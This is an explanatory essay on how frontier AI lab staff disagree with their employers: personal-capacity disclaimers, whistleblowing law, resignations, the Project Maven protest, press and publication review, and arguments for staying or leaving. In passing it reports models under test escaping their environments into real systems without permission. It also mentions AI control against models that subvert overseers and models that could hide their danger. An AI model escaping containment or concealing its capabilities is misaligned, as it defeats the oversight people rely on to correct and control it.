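# Personal views and company work at AI labs: disclaimers, resignations and whistleblowing

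## What employees can do when they disagree

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and publicly warned that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

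Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. They employ safety staff as well as people who make the models more capable. Some safety staff attack a model before its release to see what harm they can get out of it (red-teaming), some measure dangerous abilities, and some work on alignment, the problem of making a model behave as its developers intend. Their job is unusual because the company pays them to find faults in its main product and then decides for itself what to do about those faults.

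Safety staff may see a danger well before anyone outside can. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from two groups that want stronger protection for such staff, argues that employees are far better placed than a regulator to notice a risk, because the technology moves quickly and few outsiders understand it or the culture of the companies building it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, gives a hypothetical case in which a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, it gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The public doesn't know what the tests found. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week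 of each other, that models under test had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. The people running such tests can see the results first, while everyone else has to wait for the company or a victim to disclose them.

An employee with inside access can still be wrong. A tester may know about one bad result but not about the safeguards another team has since added. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's organisation to someone who could act on it, but the laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. Much of what worries safety staff is legal, so these laws may not protect them as they would an accountant who reports false invoices.

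### The terms of the job

Four ordinary features of American employment determine much of what an objector stands to lose.

Employment is usually at will. *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024) lets either party end a job of no fixed term by giving notice. The company doesn't need a good reason, but it can't fire someone for an unlawful one. Courts in many states also bar employers from firing people for reasons that violate public policy, but according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, most states look only to their constitutions and statutes to define public policy. Someone worried about a danger that no statute mentions can't count on much protection from this exception.

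A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids staff to share company information with outsiders. A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticise the company, even if the criticism uses only public facts.

Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns ownership of shares or similar units granted as pay. Employees who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not yet vested, which can be a large sum. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic.

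### Six courses of action

An employee who thinks the lab is doing something dangerous can object internally, comment publicly in their own name, join a collective letter, report to an authority, leak information, or resign. People combine these options, and some start with the less public ones before moving to more public ones.

Employees can object internally to a manager, a safety committee, a hotline or the board. The people who receive the objection can most easily change the decision, but they also control the objector's career. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, and dismissal is its most visible form. Ganz and Koch also list punitive transfers, reduced duties, and withheld promotions or training, any of which an outsider would struggle to tell apart from ordinary management. California law does bar retaliation against employees who report a violation of law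 inside the company, as LawAI explains. Safety staff face a further complication, which lawyers call duty speech. The company pays them to raise risks, so an employer can argue that a red-teamer who raised one was just doing the job and doesn't count as a whistleblower.

Employees can comment publicly in their own names, which lets them reach colleagues, journalists, legislators and rival companies. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did this in spring 2026 after Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks. He wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A comment that sticks to opinion and public facts shouldn't breach a confidentiality agreement, but it could breach a non-disparagement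 clause if the employee has signed one. It also identifies the employee to an employer who can usually fire them at will.

A collective letter normally goes to the company's leaders and, once it leaks or the signatories publish it, to the press. A small group has less protection than a large one, since dismissing thousands of signatories would cripple the company. In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Seven gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, listed a frontier lab as his current employer. All four signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests that they saw a real risk of punishment, though it doesn't prove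 that OpenAI would have punished them.

Reporting to an authority brings the matter to officials who must, at least in principle, keep secrets. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, reports of catastrophic risk go to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. A report that meets the legal tests is a protected disclosure, so the employer may not punish the employee for making it. Federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But an employee could take a real risk to make a report and then see nothing happen. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

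An unauthorised leak sends confidential material to a journalist or straight to the public. This is legally the most dangerous option, because the company can dismiss and sue the leaker, and prosecutors can bring charges if the material is a trade secret. The companies have a serious case for leaving such leaks unprotected. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a lab could obtain a competitor's algorithms or trained model by hiring one employee with access. Published details of a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. Ganz and Koch generally favour much stronger protection. They note that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of urgent or grave danger, or where wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, but they advise American legislators against following it because it would be unprecedented in the US.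 The signatories of the 2024 letter, by contrast, asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

A resignation may go unnoticed outside the employee's own team, but a public explanation can bring it to a much larger audience. According to Huamani, Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight. The person who resigns gives up salary, unvested equity and any say in what the lab does next, and generally remains bound by promises of confidentiality. Staff who are not US citizens risk more, whether they resign or the company fires them, because a work visa may depend on the employer.

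### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler way to sort these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, which he called voice. People who are loyal to an organisation put off leaving it, which gives voice more time to work. A complaint also carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave.

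In this scheme, five of the six options are forms of voice, which differ mainly in who is listening and whether the listener knows who is speaking. Resignation is exit, and the public learns very little from a quiet one. Resigning with a published explanation combines exit and voice, but a person can do it only once at each employer. Loyalty is harder to place. A researcher may feel little attachment to the company as an employer but a great deal to its stated purpose. Believing that the world is safer with this lab in the lead can be a reason to stay and argue, or to stay and say nothing.

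Hirschman also thought that exit could weaken voice. The people who mind a decline most are often the first to leave, and they would have complained the loudest. A safety team at a lab would lose its most worried members this way and become calmer, even though the models were no safer.

The scheme fits customers better than it fits staff. The chapter *Hirschman and voice* stresses that employees' relations with employers differ fundamentally from consumers' relations with firms, above all in power. An employer can take away the income of an employee who complains, while a shop can do little to a customer who complains. A company also may not respond to unhappy staff as it would to falling sales. If a lab can replace a researcher within weeks, that researcher's departure puts little pressure on it.

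### Project Maven

The best-known earlier case of staff dissent over AI is the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage, which could help improve the targeting of strikes. The protest combined three of the six courses: a leak, a collective letter and resignations. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers leaked information about Google's part in the project to the media, then signed an open letter after the press reports.

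After news of Google's work on Maven broke in March, employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to withdraw from Maven and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and later more than 4,000, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Several employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

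It is hard to say how much each step contributed, because the leak, the press coverage, the letter and the resignations all fell within about three months. Google let the existing contract run until it ended. The staff who organised these campaigns also had doubts about the method. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a study of such campaigns, quotes two anonymous Google employees who were circulating a letter later in 2018 against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. They called organising against one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and wrote that it could not be the only safeguard.

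Later events mostly support them. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its public principles. Before the 2026 Gemini deal, which covers "any lawful purpose", close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing it, and a DeepMind researcher later put the total at around a thousand. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told a magazine that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. She also said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Nolan is a critic of the company, and Google did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

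Google also had arguments in 2026 that it had lacked in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. A company could reasonably cite that example to tell its staff that refusal had serious consequences. Some contracts also make staff pressure less effective from the start. Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud agreement with the Israeli government, contained terms that ensured continuity of service and protection from external pressure, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, and protests had not ended it as of 2024.

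Google changed course on Maven amid employee dissent, but went ahead with the Gemini deal despite similar objections. We learn little from either case about what an individual employee faces when deciding whether to speak. To understand that, we need to know why lab employees who comment in public so often insist that they speak only for themselves, how reporting a concern and resigning over one work in practice, and which of the pressures that staff describe, whether from contracts, money, company rules or the fear of dismissal, are documented.

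## Why staff say they speak only for themselves

When Samuel Marks backed parts of Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, he opened his thread on X with a note: "Writing this in a personal capacity, not on behalf of my employer (Anthropic)." This is a personal-capacity disclaimer, a statement that the speaker's views are their own, not their employer's. Lab staff add similar notes to policy arguments, criticism of their own companies and sometimes technical research.

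### What three employees wrote

In the thread, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win the race. According to Marks, existing methods could nudge models towards better behaviour but could not robustly align them. To the extent that developers had a plan, he wrote, it was to make AI good enough at alignment research to align its own successors. He ended by saying that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make these outcomes less likely.

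Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon more bluntly and without a disclaimer, at least as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger switches between "I" and "we", and it isn't obvious who "we" are. In the first quotation he seems to mean people who build AI, since he was agreeing with Coxon's claim about them. In the second he could mean Anthropic or the whole field. A disclaimer would have made clear that he was not announcing a company position, but readers would still have had to guess which group he meant.

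Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company for sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to Nathan Calvin and Encode. Encode was a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and Calvin was its general counsel. It had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. On 10 October 2025, Calvin accused OpenAI of using that lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said it had asked for all his private communications about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

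Achiam responded on X the same day. He began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and said the episode didn't seem great. He added, "All views here are my own." He kept his opinion of SB 53 out of the thread. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but argued that OpenAI could fight him with public material and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also defended the company, describing its staff as humane and committed to the mission, and said he would not work there if it lacked a sincere commitment to good.

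In his opening remarks, Achiam separated himself from OpenAI by writing "all views here are my own," and indicated with the remark about his career that he thought this might not protect him. Some people took that fear as an indictment of OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the thread in *OpenAI #15* under the name thezvi, disagreed, although he is a severe critic of the company. He thought a company could reasonably expect staff not to reveal its embarrassing problems in public without permission, and that it would be remarkable for anyone in Achiam's position to feel certain of going unpunished.

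Later events at OpenAI don't show whether Achiam was right to worry. In early 2026 the company disbanded the mission alignment team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left in July 2026 after nearly nine years. He reportedly told staff that no single incident had prompted his departure and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. Several other safety leaders left around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A company might well give a critic a grander title and no team in order to sideline him, but it might also do so in an ordinary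 reorganisation, and nobody has produced evidence linking these events to the thread.

There is even less evidence about Marks and Hubinger. Nolan's report mentions no punishment of either man, but it was published within about a day of Coxon's announcement, which is far too soon to tell. Researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI supported Coxon's warning, and the Pentagon rejected it, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

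### What a disclaimer is for

The obvious purpose of a disclaimer is to stop people from taking an employee's statement as the company's. Outsiders often can't tell who is authorised to speak for a lab, especially when the speaker has a title such as "alignment science lead". They may mistake a personal forecast for a corporate admission, or a hopeful remark for a company promise. The need for a disclaimer therefore depends on how likely the confusion is and how much harm it would do. A team leader who posts about extinction has more reason to include one than a researcher who posts about a favourite programming language.

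Disclaimers don't always work. The writer Cal Newport responded to the September statements in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a headline that attributed them to the company. He quoted Hubinger and then Marks, starting the Marks quotation just after the bracketed disclaimer. Axios started its quotation at the same place, though its headline attributed the warning to "Anthropic insiders" and not to the company. Nolan did report the disclaimer. A disclaimer can be lost when somebody copies only the second post of a thread, or screenshots a post without the profile that contains it.

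A disclaimer also leaves colleagues free to disagree. If Marks had been speaking for Anthropic, a colleague who thought the danger smaller would have had to contradict the company, and not just Marks, to answer him. In a discussion in September 2025, lab staff took three positions that no single company could have adopted together. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an essay by Buteau and Bagiński, had urged worried staff to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In the discussion that followed, one participant called the race to superintelligence really bad and wished that the developers could coordinate to stop it. Another, who opposed any ban or pause, supported him in speaking his mind and wanted staff at OpenAI and other labs to feel free to do so. A third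 felt good about speeding up AI at OpenAI but would have supported an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence.

Some disclaimers give the reader information as well as a warning. Marks named his employer, so a reader who had never heard of him could see that he had inside knowledge and that Anthropic paid him. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, did not mention his employer when he argued online that campaigning for a pause in AI could backfire. A reader asked him to highlight his conflict of interest, and mentioned having become much fonder of advertising after joining Google, then slowly more cynical again after leaving. In the exchange, recorded in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo agreed and said he would edit it in. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly expects employees who promote their employer's products online to disclose the connection. Still, "I work at Anthropic"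 is a fairly limited disclosure, because it leaves out how much equity the writer holds and whether the post would raise or lower its value.

Finally, a disclaimer can help an employee keep permission to speak. Large American employers commonly let staff discuss the industry on social media if they don't pose as spokespeople or reveal confidential information. In 2012 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal law on collective action at work, published Walmart's social media policy as a lawful example. The policy suggested that staff add a line saying their posts were their own and did not necessarily reflect the company's views. An employee who adds such a line has followed that part of the rules, even if the company objects to the rest of the post.

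While defending the subpoenas in October 2025, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been clear that employees could express their own views on regulation, even where they disagreed with the company. As thezvi recorded, he cited the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, when OpenAI had told employees they were free to sign a petition supporting the bill. This is evidence in the company's favour, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047. But it covers opinions about legislation, and Achiam was criticising how the company treated its critics.

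### Press access

The rules are stricter when an employee talks to a journalist or goes on a podcast. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave an unusually frank account of this in the 2025 discussion, shortly after appearing on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He presented it as his general understanding of how large companies behave, not as Google's written policy.

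In Nanda's account, a large company lets employees speak on the record only if it trusts them not to say things that could produce a hostile headline about a safety researcher and their employer. An employee who causes trouble may not get permission again. Employees may hold alarming opinions, but they have to express them carefully in that role. They can use jargon, because a reporter can do less with "self-exfiltration" than with a model escaping from its data centre. For podcasts, communications staff often require the right to edit the recording. The podcast's makers have a reason to agree, because they want to interview other people from the same lab later.

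He did not think one uncomfortable remark would get anyone fired. The company would more likely stop approving that person's interviews, perhaps after a warning. He could imagine dismissal for someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to make inflammatory statements that damaged the employer. He was much less sure about milder cases, and noted that firing people can be difficult, particularly in Europe. He also thought giving interviews without permission was much more serious than posting something provocative that happened to spread widely. On this view, Marks and Achiam chose the easier medium, because a post on X needs no press officer and nobody else can cut it.

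A sensible argument for these rules is that reporters usually interview a Google DeepMind researcher because of where that person works, and the company will have to deal with whatever follows. Nanda pointed out that it isn't a press officer's job to decide whether a danger is grave enough to justify bad publicity. The executives who could make that decision are busy. He concluded that outsiders can learn little from an awkward media policy about whether a company makes unsafe decisions elsewhere.

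His critic answered that this gives the public a false picture, because listeners hear alignment researchers talk cheerfully about technical ideas and conclude that the scientists have things under control. The critic thought that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission for saying in passing that the race was crazy, that researcher should consider working somewhere else. Nanda accepted that people who had heard his interview might draw some wrong conclusions and said he was a little sad about it, but he thought his influence inside the company mattered more. His admission is useful evidence about press access because it was against his interest to tell people that his public appearances didn't show everything he thought.

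### Publication review

Researchers also speak through papers, which companies review before release for good reasons. A paper can reveal a trade secret, spoil a patent application, expose an unfixed security flaw, or disclose personal data. People disagree about what happens when reviewers also consider the company's reputation or competitive position.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research by introducing stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The lab placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing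 "the transformer papers" for general use now (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025), referring to the 2017 Google research behind nearly all of today's language models, including those of Google's rivals.

A delay of this kind protects a commercial lead, and most companies would do the same. Two other allegations matter more for safety. The scientists said that the lab was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, and that it had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* summarises these claims and the reply from DeepMind's side that the lab does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. Such a policy requires researchers to give the affected company time to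 fix the flaw before they publish. DeepMind also said that it publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*.

Both accounts could be true. A lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would embarrass it, and nobody can identify those few from the published total. The allegations rest on anonymous sources, who may have resented the rejection of their own work. To check, an outsider would need a list of rejected papers with the reasons, and no frontier lab publishes one.

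Some staff publish research without their company's name. A 2026 post on Nanda's page begins "Work done in a personal capacity". It compares how much reasoning different companies' models can do without writing out their steps, and an OpenAI model called Astra beats the best models from Anthropic and Google by a wide margin. The disclaimer is useful because readers might otherwise take the post as Google DeepMind's official ranking of its competitors. The disclaimer doesn't show whether anyone at Google reviewed the work first.

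OpenAI has had similar disputes. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, wrote in his farewell post that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him (Fortune, 2024, covered his departure). He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but the constraints had become too much for him. His acceptance of some limits makes his complaint more credible than one from somebody who objected to review on principle.

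The later dispute concerned economics. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it also had to build solutions, not only publish research on the problems. OpenAI told WIRED that the team rigorously studied AI's economic effects, including possible disruption.

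Kwon's position is defensible as a description of a company's job, but it is less reassuring about the research. An economist who must pair every finding about lost jobs with a remedy will publish fewer such findings, or publish them later, even if nobody orders a result suppressed. But the public evidence consists of a resignation message, a memo and some anonymous accounts. It doesn't include a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, which would be much stronger evidence of suppression.

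### Before a share offering

A company has more reason to worry about what its staff say when it is about to go public. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had filed confidentially for an offering in June and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Marks and Hubinger made their statements during this period.

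American law restricts publicity during such a period. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the general public before it publicly files a registration statement, the document that describes the business and its risks. A confidential filing doesn't lift the restriction. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly, so an interview that raises investors' interest can count even if nobody mentions shares. After the public filing, the company may promote the offering, but mostly through a prospectus that meets legal requirements. Exceptions cover ordinary factual business information and private approaches to large investors. If a company breaks the rules, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

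Google ran into this problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders days before the company went public. Google included the whole interview in its registration statement and warned investors that it might have to buy back shares if a court found a violation. Founders' statements are much easier to attribute to a company than researchers' are. A post warning that a product may kill everyone is unlikely to be an attempt to sell stock, although sceptics suspect that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon plainly expected this suspicion, because he wrote that his claim was not a marketing stunt. An enthusiastic post about what an unreleased model can do would be a bigger legal problem for the company. A genuine personal-capacity disclaimer helps a little in either case, because it supports the argument that the company wasn't speaking. It would help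 much less if the marketing department had suggested the post.

The prospectus creates another problem, because investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. If a lab told investors that it had a sound plan for controlling very advanced AI, but its head of alignment science had written publicly that it had none, investors' lawyers would quote him. His disclaimer would hardly matter, because they would be using the post to show what the company knew. Nolan notes that both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. That gives management a legitimate reason to care about consistency, and it should also push the official account towards what staff believe. However, lawyers may instead advise everyone to say less.

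### What a disclaimer can't do

A disclaimer doesn't release an employee from a confidentiality agreement, even if they say they are revealing unpublished test results "in a personal capacity". Marks discussed an incident the companies had already disclosed, his own opinions and, in general terms, his colleagues' opinions. A disclaimer also doesn't cancel a non-disparagement clause, because such a clause is meant to cover what people say for themselves.

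A disclaimer does not give staff First Amendment protection against their employer, because the amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A federal agency that fired a scientist for speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern might have to defend the firing under the Constitution, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not. Most of their American staff work at will, so they have to rely on particular statutes for protection.

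California gives employees some protection for political activity. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities, or from using the threat of dismissal to make them follow or avoid a political course. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause as well as for a party or candidate. A researcher who signs a petition for an AI bill has a decent claim to this protection, so OpenAI's assurance over SB 1047 may have promised its California staff little that they didn't already have. A researcher who publicly attacks the employer's products or legal tactics has a weaker claim. The company could say it acted because of disloyalty, disruption or a leak, and a court would have to determine the real reason.

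Federal law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It doesn't protect supervisors, which could exclude team leaders such as Marks and Hubinger, and it protects public criticism only within limits. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with their employer, a North Carolina television company, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had disparaged the product without connecting it to their working conditions. Lab staff who jointly declare that their company's models endanger the public could run into the same difficulty. Their position would be stronger if they could tie the complaint to their own work, for example to unsafe orders or to punishment for raising problems. Separate whistleblower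 statutes govern reports of danger made to the authorities.

### Reading a disclaimed statement, and silence

A disclaimed statement is good evidence of what the speaker is willing to say under their own name but weak evidence of company policy, although the speaker's job can still make it informative. Hubinger leads alignment science, so when he says there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one. His job lends less support to his 10% estimate. He can judge the technology better than most people, but nobody has a tested method for forecasting human extinction.

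Marks's remark that senior staff are more worried is a factual claim about other people, even with a disclaimer attached. He sees far more of those people than an outsider does, but the ones he sees may be unrepresentative, since safety researchers spend much of their time with colleagues who share their concerns. Checking the claim would require a survey.

A disclaimer isn't in itself a sign of courage or of a rift with management. Some executives say alarming things as part of the job. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. So an employee at that lab doesn't break a taboo by mentioning extinction. Staff take a larger risk when they accuse their own employer of something specific, as Achiam did, or say its work should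 stop.

The remarks that reach the public through official channels are also a selected sample. If Nanda is right about how companies grant press access, the people on podcasts are those whom communications staff trust, and an editor may have reviewed what they said. The average interview is therefore probably somewhat calmer than the average private conversation at the same lab. Posts on X and forum comments instead over-represent people who have strong opinions and like to argue.

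Silence is harder to interpret, because a researcher who never comments may think the company is doing well, or may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, afraid for their job, following lawyers' advice, or busy. Some are put off by the audience. One contributor to a discussion of Anthropic described the online AI safety community as the most hostile environment he spent time in, and understood why many colleagues stayed away. Others prefer to raise objections internally. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, who thought the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, wrote that he regularly said so inside the company and that this had not hurt him much, though he didn't expect the same to be true at other labs. Nanda declined to call for a ban because he thought one politically unrealistic, and he reminded critics to consider whether silent staff simply disagreed with them before concluding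 that those staff were corrupt.

We can infer more from silence when we know what staff were allowed to do. OpenAI employees who had explicit permission to sign the SB 1047 petition and didn't sign it may have disliked the bill, though some may not have trusted the permission. If a researcher who used to publish every few months stops just after a lab tightens its review, the new rules are a likely cause. We can infer almost nothing from the silence of a single employee who has never posted about AI risk.

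## Arguments for staying, speaking out and leaving

Samuel Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make a catastrophe less likely. Jacob Coxon shared much of Marks's view of the danger but left. Worried staff often agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about what one person at a lab can change. Other staff think the danger is remote and are glad to speed up the work.

### The case for working inside

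The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, after nearly seven years to take a job at Anthropic. He was going to help write the document that sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Carlsmith's essay is a strange one for a new employee to publish. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let these companies go on as they are.

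Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't easily do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, sharing what it learns with officials and setting standards for the industry. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighed its contribution to the AI race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He noted in his footnotes that the comparison should also include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, since the company has absorbed a great deal of safety talent that might do more good elsewhere.

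Carlsmith didn't think his decision depended on Anthropic being good for the world overall. He accepted that an employee mostly strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company will usually do harm. But one person's work can still do good, and he thought this was true of safety researchers he knew, some at institutions he trusted much less than Anthropic. He also considered the view that people who want to restrain AI should work from outside, because AI companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. He answered that a pause is valuable partly because it gives time for technical safety research, which somebody has to do, and that labs can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

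Other defenders of working inside labs make more practical arguments. Lab researchers can use unreleased models and far more computing power than a university can offer, and they can hand a new technique directly to the people training the next model. They may also see misconduct that an outsider would never hear about, and could report it later. A sceptic in one such debate asked when "later" would come, if nothing so far had been bad enough. People can also influence labs from outside. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. Labs took up the idea afterwards.

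A researcher's influence inside a lab is very hard to check. When a researcher persuades a manager to delay a release, the public usually hears nothing about it. A researcher who has never persuaded anybody can also claim to have influence, and may sincerely believe it. Carlsmith at least stated positions that readers can hold him to. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He also said that if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

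Carlsmith will be judging all this himself, after months or years among colleagues who may change his mind. He acknowledged that risk, along with the pull of salary and equity, and planned to keep talking to people with other views. But he declined to commit in advance to distrusting his future conclusions. That's reasonable for someone who expects to learn from the job, though he might not notice if he were simply adopting the company's outlook. Buteau and Bagiński, whose 2025 essay urged worried staff to speak out, proposed that people ask themselves before joining how surprised they would be to find, some years later, that they had quit with regret, or had got along with everyone and stopped pushing.

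Some staff see no conflict. An OpenAI employee who answered that essay thought dangerous superintelligence was worth worrying about in the long run but called the odds of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny". The employee argued that killing everyone is very hard, that few people want to do it, and that many would work to prevent it once the danger became apparent. The employee also argued that faster progress would help more people. A pause would deny them those benefits, break promises, and let unused computing power pile up, so progress might jump when the pause ended.

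If the odds are tiny, nobody needs a special excuse for working at a lab. It is convenient for people who work on capabilities to believe they are, but most engineers believe their products are useful, and they are often right. The argument is weaker in assuming that people will see the danger in time, since many safety researchers worry that a capable model could hide it.

### If a less careful rival would lead

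Carlsmith thought the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway. Lab staff often argue more specifically that if their company slowed down, a less careful one would lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, grants that commercial success has been extremely useful to Anthropic in influencing policy. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

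Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in 2026, came to worry about the effects of this belief. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh still says that the company's founders started from a sincere premise and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. But Zarkesh argues that anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might leave Anthropic behind.

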